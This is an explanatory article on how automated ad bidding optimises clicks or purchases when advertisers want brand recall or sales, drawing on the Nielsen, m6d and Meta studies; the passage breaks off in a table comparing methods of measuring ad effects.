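# When automated advertising optimises clicks or conversions but the advertiser wants brand recall or attitude change

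## How automated ad buying works and what brand advertisers want from it

Online advertising platforms such as Google, Facebook and LinkedIn sell the chance to show an ad to a particular person at a particular moment, and software does most of the buying and selling. An advertiser supplies a budget, an intended audience, pictures and text, and a target such as clicks or purchases. Software called an *optimiser* then chooses the audience, price, placement or wording to raise that target. This suits advertisers who want clicks or purchases. Many advertisers want people to remember the brand or think better of it, but these effects are slower and a computer cannot count them as they happen. These advertisers often settle for a *proxy metric*, a quickly measured quantity that stands in for the goal, and the optimiser raises the proxy.

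Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned more than 70% of its revenue from online advertising in 2025. In its annual report for that year, it distinguishes performance advertising, which aims at an immediate action, from brand advertising, which aims at people's awareness of a product and their affinity for it. Most of the industry calls performance advertising "direct response". A shoe shop might run a *direct-response ad* to get a sale that afternoon, and a *brand ad* to change what people remember, know or feel about the shop, so that they think of it when their shoes wear out.

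### The auction and the bid

An *impression* is one showing of one ad to one person, and platforms generally sell impressions by auction. When somebody opens a page or an app with room for an ad, the platform picks a winner from the ads whose targeting fits that person. In the textbook version, the highest bidder wins but pays a price set by the second-highest bid. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) explains that if buyers paid their own bids, they would hide their true valuations and keep adjusting their bids in response to one another. When the price comes from somebody else's bid, a buyer does best by bidding what the impression is worth to them.

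What is one impression worth? To an advertiser who wants sales, only the chance of a sale. Hence the rule at the centre of automated buying:

*bid = value of the event × predicted probability of the event*

If a sale is worth $50 to the shoe shop and the software estimates the probability of a sale at 1 in 1,000, it multiplies the two and bids 5 cents. *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* (2024) describes this calculation as ordinary practice among the intermediaries that bid for advertisers. The probability comes from a statistical model trained on logs of past impressions and the conversions that followed. A *conversion* is any action the advertiser wants and can record, usually a purchase or a sign-up.

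Platforms use different versions of this rule. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025), which uses LinkedIn's system as its example, gives the ranking score for a click campaign as the bid per click, times the predicted *click-through rate* (CTR, clicks divided by impressions), times 1,000. Meta, which owns Facebook, multiplies the bid by the estimated action rate and adds a score for the ad's quality, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They also note that Meta's machine learning controls all three quantities and that Meta does not report the individual bids to the advertiser.

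An advertiser seldom names a price for an impression. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the advertiser states a goal and a constraint, such as getting as many conversions as possible at an average cost of no more than $20 each, and the software works out the bids. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) writes such a bid as a multiplier times the target cost times the predicted probability of conversion. If the winner pays its own bid, an impression with probability *p* of a conversion costs multiplier × target × *p*, so each conversion costs multiplier × target on average, whatever *p* is. The software can therefore buy impressions from likely and unlikely customers at the same cost per conversion, and keep to the ceiling by adjusting only the multiplier.

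Setting bids by hand is becoming harder. According to *Explaining AI marketing* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI made automated bidding the default for new groups of ads in ChatGPT in August 2026, and Microsoft planned to remove the maximum-price-per-click field from new campaigns with automated strategies on 1 October 2026.

### What the choice of target decides

In a simple campaign, the event the advertiser picks has the same value for everybody, but its predicted probability varies from person to person. Choosing a different event therefore changes which people are worth bidding for.

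Meta's *Bidding overview* compares two versions of an app campaign. Both have app installs as their general objective and pay by the impression, but their optimisation goals differ. With reach as the goal, the advertiser spends about $10 per 1,000 daily unique views. With installs as the goal, it spends about $10 per install, and Facebook delivers the ad to people who are more likely to install similar apps. Meta's *Ad Set*, the reference page for these settings, lists about thirty goals. Most are on-screen actions, such as following a link, loading a page, liking a post or making a purchase. One, ad recall lift, concerns memory, and a later section covers Facebook's attempt to make it work.

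Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how much a campaign's goal affects who sees its ads. They looked at A/B tests, in which an advertiser runs two or more versions of a campaign on randomly separated groups of users. They selected 46,912 tests whose versions shared the same goal, intended audience, budget and bidding, yet the versions still reached different kinds of people. The standardised difference between audiences exceeded 0.2, a common threshold for a difference that matters, in 14.4% of comparisons when the goal was conversions and 5.07% when it was awareness. Their explanation is that Meta shows each version to the people most likely to act on it when the goal is conversions, but spreads the ad over as many people as possible when the goal is awareness or reach. Four of the five authors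 work for Meta, at least part-time, which gave them access to the numerical profiles that Meta uses to rank ads for each user and that outsiders cannot see.

The content of an ad also affects who sees it. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) compared a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad run on Facebook with the same budget and bidding strategy. Although both had the same gender-neutral target audience, on average over 75% of the people shown the bodybuilding ad were men and over 90% of those shown the cosmetics ad were women. Changing the image affected who saw an ad far more than changing the headline did. The researchers could not see the mechanism inside Facebook that led to these differences.

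The optimisation target also determines which version of an ad people see. An advertiser typically loads several ads into a group. Under the "Optimize" setting described in Google's *Use ad rotation*, the ads with the best expected click performance enter the auction more often, and the weighting grows stronger as data comes in. With automated bidding for conversions, expected conversions count as well. An ad that few people click can soon almost stop appearing, however well people who saw it remember it. Google offers a "Do not optimize" setting but recommends it to almost no one. Rijo reports that Google also now runs machine-written ad text only when its system predicts that the text will outperform the advertiser's own.

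### Brand outcomes, lift and the holdout group

Brand advertisers would usually like to count answers to a handful of survey questions, and Google's *Set up Brand Lift* gives typical wordings.

- **Ad recall** is the share of people who say, when asked, that they remember seeing the ad. Google asks which of several brands a person has recently seen online video advertising for.
- **Awareness** is whether people have heard of the brand at all.
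- **Association** is whether they connect it with a particular idea. Google added this one in 2026, and Adegbola, in *Google Ads adds “Association” metric to Brand Lift Studies*, gives "premium" and "sustainable" as examples of ideas an advertiser might pick.
- **Favourability** is whether they have a positive opinion of it.
- **Intention to buy** is which brand they expect to choose next time. A weaker question, consideration, asks only which brands they would consider.

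A percentage from such a survey doesn't show the ad's effect on its own, because most people had heard of BMW before this month's campaign. The advertiser needs to know the *incremental* part, which is the part the ad caused. The cleanest way to measure it is with a *holdout group*, people whom the platform picks at random and keeps from seeing the ads. *Lift* is the difference in an outcome between people who could see the ads and the holdout group. When the outcome is a survey answer, it is called *brand lift*. Google's version, according to *About Brand Lift*, compares the answers of people who saw the ads with those of people who were eligible to see them but did not.

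The comparison fails if the two groups differ in some other way, which is a real risk when software targets the most responsive people. According to Burtch and colleagues, Meta addresses this in its lift tests by running the whole selection process for the holdout group too. If the ad wins an auction for somebody in the holdout, the system removes it just before display and shows the next-best ad. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance in 3,204 such tests, where only 0.16% of the comparisons exceeded the 0.2 threshold.

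Here is how the arithmetic looks for two invented ads.

| Invented figures | Remember the ad, among people who could see it | Say they remember it, in the holdout group | Lift in ad recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 21% | 20% | 1 percentage point |
| Ad B | 24% | 20% | 4 percentage points |

Nobody in the holdout group saw the ad, but 20% said they remembered it, because people misremember or confuse one ad with another. Without the holdout group, the full 21% recall for ad A would be attributed to the ad, when it raised recall by one percentage point.

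### Two ads and two winners

Suppose the invented ads have CTRs of 1.0% for A and 0.4% for B. Perhaps A is a discount offer with a large button and B is a short film about the brand. If a million people see each ad once, A yields 10,000 clicks and 10,000 extra people who remember it, while B yields 4,000 clicks and 40,000 extra people who remember it.

Suppose the advertiser sets clicks as the target and values a click at $2. Under the bidding rule, a thousand impressions of A are worth $20 and a thousand of B are worth $8. If rivals bid $12 for the same thousand, A wins and B never appears. The advertiser's own choice between versions also favours A, so the whole budget is spent on A. For every million people shown A instead of B, the advertiser gains 6,000 clicks, but 30,000 fewer people remember the ad.

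The order flips if the formula uses a different event, even though the auction, the bidding rule and the ads stay the same. Suppose the advertiser values each extra person who remembers the ad at 50 cents, and the software somehow knows the probabilities. A thousand impressions of A are then worth $5 and a thousand of B are worth $20, so B outbids the $12 rivals and A does not.

The click target does harm in this example because the ad that gets more clicks is the one fewer people remember. If the ads people click were also the ads they remember, the advertiser could optimise for clicks without harm and wouldn't need a survey. We would need data to know how often real ads behave like A and B.

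This kind of problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he remarked that the stable statistical relationships economists had found involving the money supply tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The same thing might happen in advertising. Among ordinary ads, clicks and memory may well rise together, because a dull ad gets neither. But an optimiser that searches thousands of combinations of ad and person for the highest CTR will also find ones where people click for an unrelated reason, such as a button that is easy to hit by accident, so clicks and memory no longer rise together among the combinations it picks.

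### Three difficulties

Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, call the click-through rate (CTR) an intermediate proxy for what an advertiser really cares about, more purchases now and in the future. They say that algorithms that match ads to people by CTR have made spending more efficient, but warn that relying on the CTR too much can distract from the real goal and lead to very poor spending decisions. Even when the goal is brand awareness, Google's *What to track based on your advertising goals* recommends tracking impressions, reach, frequency and engagement, with the CTR as the measure of engagement on search pages. Recall is also a proxy for later sales, so if the people who click on one ad buy and the people who remember another do not, the first is the better ad.

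The advertiser's goal is also seldom observed. The platform records whether each impression produces a click, but it has data on recall only when somebody answers a survey. For a high-performing campaign, Google expects to detect lift after about 2,000 responses per question. If each of the invented ads had its own survey of 2,000 people, half of them in the holdout group, the standard error on each lift would be about 1.8 percentage points, which is larger than A's entire effect. The 3-point gap between the ads is only slightly larger than its own standard error, so the surveys could easily fail to show that B is better. A difference in clicks would show up much sooner. After 5,000 impressions of each ad, A would have about 50 clicks and B about 20, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

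It is hard to measure an ad's effect by counting sales, because purchases vary so much from person to person. Lewis and colleagues describe a typical retail campaign, based on experiments at Yahoo, that raises sales by 5% over two weeks. The gain is 35 cents per person, while the standard deviation of purchases across people is $75. An experiment on two million people would probably detect that gain, but one on 200,000 people would miss it 74% of the time.

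Brand advertisers often see the results they want only after a delay. A shoe ad, for example, may lead to a sale when the viewer's old shoes wear out, long after the campaign has ended. The part of an ad's effect that arrives after the campaign is its *carryover*. Lewis and colleagues report that analysts commonly stop counting sales one to four weeks after a campaign, although any later sales the ad causes are also part of its return. They stop early because a longer window usually captures more of the effect but adds even more unrelated buying, which makes the estimate less certain. Bids have to be placed before these later sales are known. *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* points out that the bidding rule also maximises the expected payoff of the current impression, rather than the payoff over the whole period in which the advertiser will encounter that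 person again.

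## Clicks compared with brand surveys: Nielsen's campaigns of 2011

In September 2011 the market research company Nielsen published evidence on how often real ads behave like the invented ads A and B. *Beyond Clicks and Impressions* compared the CTRs of online campaigns with survey answers and shop sales, and found virtually no relationship with either. Earlier research had also raised doubts about clicks. In the early days of banner ads, the IAB, the trade body for online advertising, and the research firm MBinteractive jointly reported gains in awareness and purchase intent without clickthroughs. Cassar (2009), in *Is The Ad Biz Through With Click Through*, plotted CTR against return on investment for 200 campaigns that Nielsen had tracked, and found a correlation of −0.07. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and this one is so close to 0 that knowing a campaign's CTR would not have helped anyone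 guess its return.

### What Nielsen measured

A tag in each ad recorded who saw it, wherever it appeared online. Nielsen used Facebook to poll some of those people, along with a control group of similar age and sex who had not seen the ad. The poll's five questions covered ad recall over the past seven days, awareness, association with the ad's message, favourability, and intention to buy in the next month. Nielsen calls the last measure both "purchase consideration" and "purchase intent".

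Across more than 500 campaigns over a year and a half, recall was 6 percentage points higher on average among people who had seen the ads. Message association was 4 points higher and awareness 3. Favourability and purchase consideration differed by about a point or less. Nielsen's explanation is that these two require people to change an opinion or a plan, which is harder than getting them to notice something.

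Nielsen then correlated each of the five lifts with CTR. It charted the results without giving the numbers or saying how many of the 500 campaigns they covered. According to Nielsen, four of the measures had no relationship to CTR and recall had a small positive one. Nielsen suggests that a more noticeable ad is more likely to be both clicked and remembered. This is plausible, and it may also explain why the relationship is so weak. To click on an ad, a person has to notice it and usually also has to want something right then, which has little to do with whether other people remember the ad.

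For sales, Nielsen used its Homescan panel of households that record what they buy. It plotted each campaign's CTR against its effect on shop sales and got a random scatter, so choosing the campaigns with the highest CTRs would not have identified the ones that raised sales the most.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

Nielsen sold both the brand surveys and the sales tracking, and it ends its paper by urging advertisers to adopt brand measures. Facebook, which did sell clicks, gave the same advice a year later, but it was trying to attract advertisers who were used to television. Facebook's *Making Digital Brand Campaigns Better* reported that, across nearly 50 campaigns, 99% of the sales generated came from people who saw the ads without interacting with them. But few people click. If 0.4% of viewers click, as with ad B, and they account for 1% of the sales, a clicker accounts for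 about two and a half times as much in sales as the average viewer.

Noise in the surveys could have hidden a real relationship. Nielsen does not give its sample sizes, but IAB (2015) advises aiming for 200 respondents and surveying only campaigns of at least 15 million impressions. Even at a CTR of 0.1%, such a campaign gets 15,000 clicks, enough to measure the CTR almost exactly. The lift is much less certain. With 200 people who saw the ad, 200 who did not, and about 20% of each group answering yes, its standard error is 4 percentage points, as large as the average lifts Nielsen reported.

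Suppose true lifts also vary between campaigns with a standard deviation of 4 points. Half the variance in measured lift would then be due to chance, which would multiply any correlation with CTR by √0.5, or about 0.7. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as roughly 0.4, which is too large to call "no relationship". So survey noise could have hidden a weak correlation but probably not a strong one.

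The sales chart is less convincing, because the scatter might have looked random even if clicks and sales had been related. In the Yahoo experiments that Lewis and colleagues describe, 200,000 people were usually too few to detect a typical campaign's effect on sales. Grocery spending varies less from person to person than spending at a large retailer, but a household panel is a small sample, and only some of its members saw any given ad.

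The control groups are another weakness. Nielsen matched them to the exposed group on demographics, but two women of 35 can differ greatly in how much they care about running shoes, and ad software targets the one who cares. Even small differences like this matter because ads have small effects. *Close Enough?* (2022) collected 1,673 randomised ad trials, and the median campaign raised conversions by only 9%. If a control group was 9% less interested to begin with, an ad that did nothing would appear to have the same effect. However, this bias should have created a positive correlation between CTR and lift, because a campaign that software aims at existing fans gets a high CTR and an inflated lift. Nielsen found almost no correlation.

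A bigger problem with applying the result to an optimiser is that Nielsen compared whole campaigns for different products. A soup campaign on a games site and a car campaign on a news site have different CTRs for many reasons, but an optimiser chooses only among ads for the same product.

Google's *Measuring the Impact of Online Video on Brand Metrics* (2015) describes a comparison of this kind by YouTube's own marketing team. The team had seven videos for a campaign meant to raise brand measures. Without quick survey results, it had been judging them by view-through rate, the share of people who watch a video ad when they could skip it. When the surveys came in, the team found that videos with higher view-through rates did not always have higher brand lift, and it changed the mix before spending most of the budget. Google gives no figures, and it was promoting its survey tool. With only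 seven videos, a correlation would also have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The case is good evidence that view-through rate and brand lift can rank videos differently, but too limited to show how often this happens.

Some quick measures have done better than clicks. Google's *Understanding how viewability relates to brand metrics for video ads* (2015) found that the longer an ad stayed on screen, the higher the lift in awareness and consideration. Some of this could be selection, since people who already like a brand may leave its ads running. But time on screen measures how much advertising a person received, so it probably has some bearing on memory. *PROXIMA* (2026) tested early engagement measures in 80 simulated experiments, using data from the ad company Criteo and from a video app, and found that they led to the right decision 98.4% of the time. This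 shows that quick measures can work well for some goals, but neither dataset includes brand surveys, so the result doesn't show that CTR is a good guide to recall.

### Picking the best of 100 ads

Suppose an advertiser has 100 ads and runs the one with the highest CTR. How much brand lift does it get from a weak correlation? Measure both quantities in standard deviations from the average ad, and assume that both follow a normal distribution. If their correlation is *r*, then

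*brand lift = r × CTR + an unrelated remainder*

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning ad's expected CTR is that far above the average ad's. The remainder is unrelated to CTR, so it averages zero among winners. The expected gain in brand lift is therefore 2.5 × *r* standard deviations. The table converts this to percentage points, again assuming true lift varies between ads with a standard deviation of 4 points.

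| Correlation between CTR and brand lift | Average gain in brand lift, in standard deviations | The same gain in percentage points | Chance that the chosen ad has below-average lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 10 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the advertiser gets a tenth of the available improvement, while its dashboard shows an ad with an outstanding CTR. Choosing from more ads barely helps. The best of 1,000 ads is about 3.2 standard deviations above average in CTR, which raises the expected gain in brand lift from 0.25 to 0.32 standard deviations.

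A noisy survey of a few ads identifies a good one much better than clicks do. With 200 people in each group, as above, measured lift has a correlation of about 0.7 with true lift. The best of ten draws is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so an advertiser who surveys ten ads and runs the one with the highest measured lift can expect a gain of about 1.1 standard deviations in true lift. That is more than four times the expected gain from ranking 100 ads by clicks, but it requires 4,000 survey answers.

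All of this assumes a fixed set of 100 ads, but in practice people and software write new ads after seeing which ones won, and this can lower *r* itself. Suppose that noticeability, Nielsen's explanation for the recall result, accounts for a tenth of the variance in CTR and a tenth of the variance in recall lift, and that the two have nothing else in common. Their correlation is then √(0.1 × 0.1), or 0.1. If copywriters find that teasing headlines get clicks, and use them in some ads and not others until the variance in CTR doubles, noticeability accounts for only a twentieth of that variance and *r* falls to 0.07. If the headlines also irritate people, *r* can turn negative, and searching through more ads then makes the expected result worse.

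### A traffic goal that raised purchase intent

More recent figures from Brainlabs, an advertising agency, suggest that traffic goals don't always waste a brand's money. Haynes (2025), in *46 Meta Studies, 225 Campaigns*, pooled brand lift studies of British campaigns for ten brands. One of the campaign goals was "View Content", which aims to get people to look at a product and is much closer to a goal of clicks than to one of brand recall. Campaigns with this goal raised intention to buy the product by 8.0%, against an average of 4.2% for all goals. When they used informal ads like those people shoot on their phones, the figure was 9.7%. Haynes used a statistical model to separate the effect of the goal from that of the ad type, but gives no margins of error.

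Campaigns with different goals also reached different people. In the holdout groups, 69% already knew the brand when the goal was reach, compared with 82% for other goals. Meta's software selected a different audience for each goal, so differences in results between goals partly reflect differences in audience.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, analyse this problem, which researchers call *divergent delivery*, in which the platform shows different ads to different mixes of people, even during an experiment. In their example, a landscape gardener tests an ad about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. The platform first splits the audience at random, making each person eligible for only one ad. Its software then picks whom to show the ad to within each half, and it may pick craft enthusiasts for the first ad and nature lovers for the second. If the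 second ad does better, the gardener cannot tell whether its message was better or whether nature lovers would have responded to any ad for the business.

The same thing can happen with campaign goals. Suppose an ad raises intention to buy by 10 points among people already shopping for the product and by 2 points among everyone else. A traffic campaign whose audience is three-quarters shoppers gets a lift of 8 points, while a reach campaign with the same ad and an audience of one-quarter shoppers gets 4. These invented figures reproduce almost the whole gap that Haynes found, though the ad has the same effect on each kind of person in both campaigns. A worse ad can even score higher than a better one. If the traffic campaign used an ad with lifts of only 9 and 1, it would still get 7 points, compared with 4 for the better ad in the reach campaign.

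A holdout group does not solve this problem. It makes each campaign's lift a fair estimate for the people that campaign reached, but as Braun and Schwartz point out, the two lifts still measure effects on different groups of people. They ran into this in 2018 when they tested 12 Facebook recruitment ads for the City of Detroit alongside two unrelated public service announcements, each with its own holdout group. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for a patrol officer. The gap is small, but gender was one of the few characteristics that Facebook reported. The software also relies on traits that the advertiser never sees, so nobody outside the company can correct for them.

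Automated targeting continues when an advertiser optimises for views instead of clicks. Zhang (2024), in *Leveraging Facebook for Behavioral Insights*, ran Facebook ads for magazine articles under two settings, one optimising for clicks and the other for views or reach. The audiences differed in age, gender and region between the two settings, and under both, ads within a single test also reached different groups.

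Experimenters can reduce the problem when they compare ads. Burtch and colleagues examined 181,890 A/B tests, and 22% of the audience comparisons exceeded their threshold for a meaningful difference. They found no imbalance in tests where every version had the same goal, targeting, budget, bidding and placement, but only 20 tests met that standard. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on how comments affect the response to a post, had a budget large enough to reach nearly everybody in the chosen audience, so the software could leave out few people.

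Giving every version the same goal does not help someone compare goals, because changing the goal changes the audience. An advertiser may not mind that the audiences differ. If Meta's traffic goal finds people whom the ad can persuade, then finding them is part of what the advertiser pays for, and the 8.0% is a real gain among those people. The advertiser also needs to know what each campaign costs, which Haynes does not report. If a reach campaign covers three times as many people for the same money, the reach campaign would persuade more people in total with a lift of 4 points than the traffic campaign would with a lift of 8.

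### Whether brand measures predict sales

Nielsen's case against clicks would matter less if survey answers had no connection to sales either, and its evidence for a connection is thin. Among campaigns with both a survey and a sales measurement, those that raised purchase intent also raised shop sales, while those that left intent flat had no significant effect on sales. Nielsen says this rests on "a small number of cases" but does not give the number. A month later it published a summary with a stronger title, *Research Shows Link Between Online Brand Metrics and Offline Sales* (2011), and repeated the caveat in the text.

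The finding also concerns purchase intent, one of the measures that ads changed least. They changed recall most, but Nielsen offers no evidence that recall predicts sales, so an advertiser who switched from clicks to recall because of this paper might not be choosing a better proxy for sales. The brand measures also don't always rise together. Google describes two ads for a Nissan car in Canada that both raised awareness, though one raised recall much more. MediaPost's *Disconnect*, a trade press report from November 2011, covers a Nielsen case study of a household product whose ads did well on message association but had less effect on purchase consideration.

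*Advertising and Brand Attitudes* (2018), which followed 575 brands over five years, treats recent satisfaction as the attitude closest to sales, because if advertising sells more of a product, more people should report being satisfied recent customers. This is sensible, but it works because the satisfaction question partly measures whether the person bought the product, which questions about recall and awareness do not.

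An advertiser who ultimately wants sales therefore cannot dismiss clicks just because they correlate poorly with recall. If the correlation between clicks and recall is 0.1 and the correlation between recall and sales is 0.3, the correlation between clicks and sales could still be anything from about −0.9 to almost 1. The advertiser would need data on both clicks and purchases to narrow that range.

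## Training ad targeting on clicks, site visits or purchases

In *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues asked whether software that learns to find people who click also finds people who buy. This question is closer to an optimiser's daily work than Nielsen's comparison of finished campaigns. The team worked for m6d, a company that bought ad space for well-known brands and chose who saw the ads, and had data on both clicks and purchases for 58 campaigns that ran in 2011.

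The team could not answer this with ordinary campaign data, which covers only people the targeting software had already selected. For each campaign, they showed ads to about 5,000 randomly chosen web browsers a day for one to five months, while the normal targeted campaign ran separately. They recognised each browser by its cookie, a small file stored on the computer. As far as the team could tell, no one using these browsers had clicked on the brand's ads, visited its website or bought from it before. The team recorded whether each user clicked, visited certain pages of the brand's site, or made a purchase within a week.

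For every campaign, the team trained three separate models to predict clicks, site visits and purchases. All three used the same information, such as the age of the cookie, the computer's operating system and which of 100 popular websites the browser had visited. The team then tested how well all three models predicted purchases, using browsers not included in the training data. If clickers resemble buyers, a model that finds clickers should also find buyers.

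### How well each model found buyers

The team scored the models in two ways. The first score, AUC ("area under the curve"), is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

The other score, *lift at 20%*, is the number of purchases made by the fifth of browsers that the model ranks highest, divided by the number expected from a random fifth. A score of 2 means twice as many purchases as chance would give. The score measures how well a model finds buyers, whether or not the ad influenced them, and is unrelated to the lift measured with holdout groups.

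The click-trained models had a mean AUC of 0.49, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The purchase-trained models averaged 0.53, a small but significant improvement on chance, and the models trained on site visits did significantly better than the purchase-trained ones. The models ranked in the same order by lift at 20%.

| What the model learned to predict | Lift at 20% | Share of all purchases found in the top-ranked fifth |
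|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.91 | 18% |
| Site visits | 1.61 | 32% |
| Purchases | 1.21 | 24% |
| Nothing (random choice) | 1.00 | 20% |

An advertiser who used the click model to choose a fifth of the audience would have reached about as many purchasers by choosing at random. The model seemed to work in some campaigns, but it did worse than chance in about as many. In campaigns with enough purchases for a reliable score, the click models' AUCs were near 0.5, the score expected from random ranking.

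To explain why clickers were so unlike buyers, Dalessandro and colleagues point to earlier research in which a small group of people produced a large share of all clicks, and to fraud by programs that generate clicks but no purchases. They also suspect that years of judging ads by click-through rate had led the industry to use many flashy designs that promised prizes and attracted people with no interest in the product. If so, the result is partly specific to the banner ads of 2011, and clicks on a plainer ad might be more informative.

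### Why site visits beat purchases at predicting purchases

Purchases were so rare that a model trained on site visits predicted them better than one trained on purchases. Almost half the campaigns had fewer than one purchase per million impressions, and none had more than one per thousand. At one per million, a company would have to show 100 million ads to collect 100 purchases to train the model on.

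Statisticians divide a model's error into two parts:

*expected squared error = bias² + variance*

A model's prediction error comes from bias, variance and unavoidable noise, which is the same for every model. *Bias* is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, for example because the model was trained to predict the wrong event. *Variance* is the error that comes from having a small sample, in which two or three chance purchases can greatly change the model's estimate of a typical buyer. Training on purchases gives high variance. Training on site visits removes much of that variance but adds some bias, because visits are only a proxy for purchases.

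Suppose the shoe shop is choosing between advertising to readers of a running magazine and readers of a news site, so it shows its ad to 100,000 of each. The magazine's readers are in fact three times as likely to buy. These are invented figures for how many of each event the shop should expect, and how often the count would be higher for the magazine's readers.

| Event | Expected among runners | Expected among news readers | Chance that the runners have the higher count |
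|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 3 | 1 | 78% |
| Site visits | 200 | 150 | over 99% |
| Clicks | 80 | 120 | under 1% |

Purchases are the right thing to count, but they are so rare that the shop fails to identify the better audience more than a fifth of the time. Site visits understate the runners' advantage, giving a ratio of 4 to 3 instead of 3 to 1. They still almost always rank the two groups correctly, which is all the shop needs to decide whom to reach first. To set a bid, it would also need the actual probability of a purchase, which it could estimate by using the few purchases it has to rescale the visit model's scores.

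Clicks are also plentiful, but in this example they point to the wrong group, and more click data would only make the shop more confident in that choice.

The advantage of a proxy shrinks as purchases accumulate. If the shop showed its ad to a million people in each group, it would expect 30 purchases from runners and 10 from news readers. Purchases would then identify the right group more than 99% of the time and give a fair estimate of the ratio between the two groups' purchase rates. In the m6d results, site visits likewise helped most in campaigns with few purchases. Only four campaigns had hundreds of purchases, too few to show whether training on site visits or purchases is better when purchases are plentiful.

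### Optimising 70,000 Meta campaigns for clicks or purchases

The m6d team tested its models on records of past impressions. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues set a live optimiser to pursue each target in turn and measured what advertisers got for their money (*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, 2024). Their week-long experiment on Facebook and Instagram in autumn 2021 covered 70,909 campaigns from more than 160 countries.

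All of these advertisers had asked Meta to optimise for purchases on their own websites or apps. For each campaign, the researchers kept the purchase goal for 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget, and switched the goal to clicks for another 5% of each, using the same ads. Each part had its own holdout group, a random tenth of its users, because the two goals lead the software to different people. The researchers compared purchases in each part with those in its holdout to calculate the number of incremental customers, then divided the spending by that number to get the cost of each one. Haynes' figures on campaign goals lack this cost comparison.

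Most of the individual experiments were too small for an advertiser to learn much from. In the median campaign, the purchase version reached 6,911 people, of whom 7 bought something, and its holdout group had 767 people and no buyers. The researchers treated each campaign's result as its true effect plus random noise of a known size, and worked out which spread of true effects would best explain all 70,909 results together.

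| Median estimates | Purchase goal | Click goal | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental customers per $1,000 | 26.2 | 20.0 | |
| Cost per incremental customer | $38.16 | $49.93 | 31% |
| The same, for advertisers with lower past spending | $12.37 | $15.82 | 28% |
| The same, for advertisers with higher past spending | $74.06 | $103.03 | 39% |
| Cost per incremental customer buying six months later | $112.69 | $154.77 | 37% |

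The click figures are the median result under the purchase goal minus the median loss. The size of the gap depends on how the researchers handle noise, but the purchase goal does better with both methods. The raw medians give an increase of 55%, from $23.63 to $36.69.

The last row is the closest to a long-run result. Wernerfelt and colleagues again compared the ad groups with the holdouts, this time on purchases during a single week six months after the experiment. The purchase goal still performed better, so it was not just bringing forward sales that would have happened a little later. The cause is less clear. Ads with the purchase goal may have reached people whom the product suited, but people who visited a shop's site because of the first ad may also have received more of its ads over the following months.

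The choice of campaigns could have favoured the purchase goal. A campaign entered the main analysis only if its purchase version recorded at least three conversions, while its click version could have none. Campaigns whose purchase version did well by chance were therefore more likely to be included. However, when the researchers analysed all 187,922 campaigns without this filter, they found a percentage loss of similar size. They also had to use a simpler click optimiser than Meta's real one. In a separate check, the simpler optimiser's cost per purchase was 10% higher, and allowing for this barely changed the main result.

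Meta had a commercial interest in the answer. The purchase goal relies on data that advertisers' websites send to Meta, and Apple had begun letting iPhone users block such tracking that year. Two of the four authors worked for Meta at the time, though the company had no right to stop publication based on the results.

Clicks look much more useful here than in the m6d study, since the click goal still produced about three-quarters as many incremental customers as the purchase goal. Part of the reason may be price, as the median click version reached 8,384 people, 21% more than the purchase version, with the same share of the budget. Meta's click model also used information about users that came partly from their past purchases. And an ad can win customers without any targeting. The experiment had no version that showed ads to random people, so we cannot tell whether optimising for clicks was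 any better than not optimising.

About 10% of campaigns would have gained more customers per dollar by optimising for clicks instead of purchases. Wernerfelt and colleagues suggest that optimising for purchases sometimes targets people who were going to buy anyway, while optimising for clicks reaches a wider group that the ad can still persuade. Their method estimates the share of such campaigns but cannot identify them, because each campaign's data is too noisy.

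### Purchases that the ad did not cause

Even a purchase goal is a proxy, because the optimiser learns from purchases that follow an ad, while the advertiser benefits only from purchases that the ad causes. Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising*, measured the difference with randomised holdout groups for more than 200,000 American advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, all using the purchase goal. The ads increased the number of buyers by 13%, so about 100 of every 113 buyers would have bought without them. They brought in $3.31 of revenue per dollar spent. At that rate, a shop that keeps less than 30 cents of each dollar of sales would lose money on the ads unless the new customers came back. Meta employed or paid all seven authors.

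An advertiser without a holdout group might compare people who saw its ad with people who did not. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, tested this method on 12 Facebook campaigns that had been run as true experiments. For each campaign, they left out the holdout group, estimated the ad's effect from the remaining data, and compared the estimate with the experiment's result. One campaign, for a retailer, covered 25.5 million people.

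| Method | Estimated increase in purchases among people who saw the ad |
|---|---|
| Compare them with people who did not see it | 416% |
| Compare them with people of the same age and sex who did not see it | 221% |
| Compare them with people who looked equally likely to see it, judging by thousands of facts about their behaviour | 102% |
| Use the randomised holdout group | 77% |

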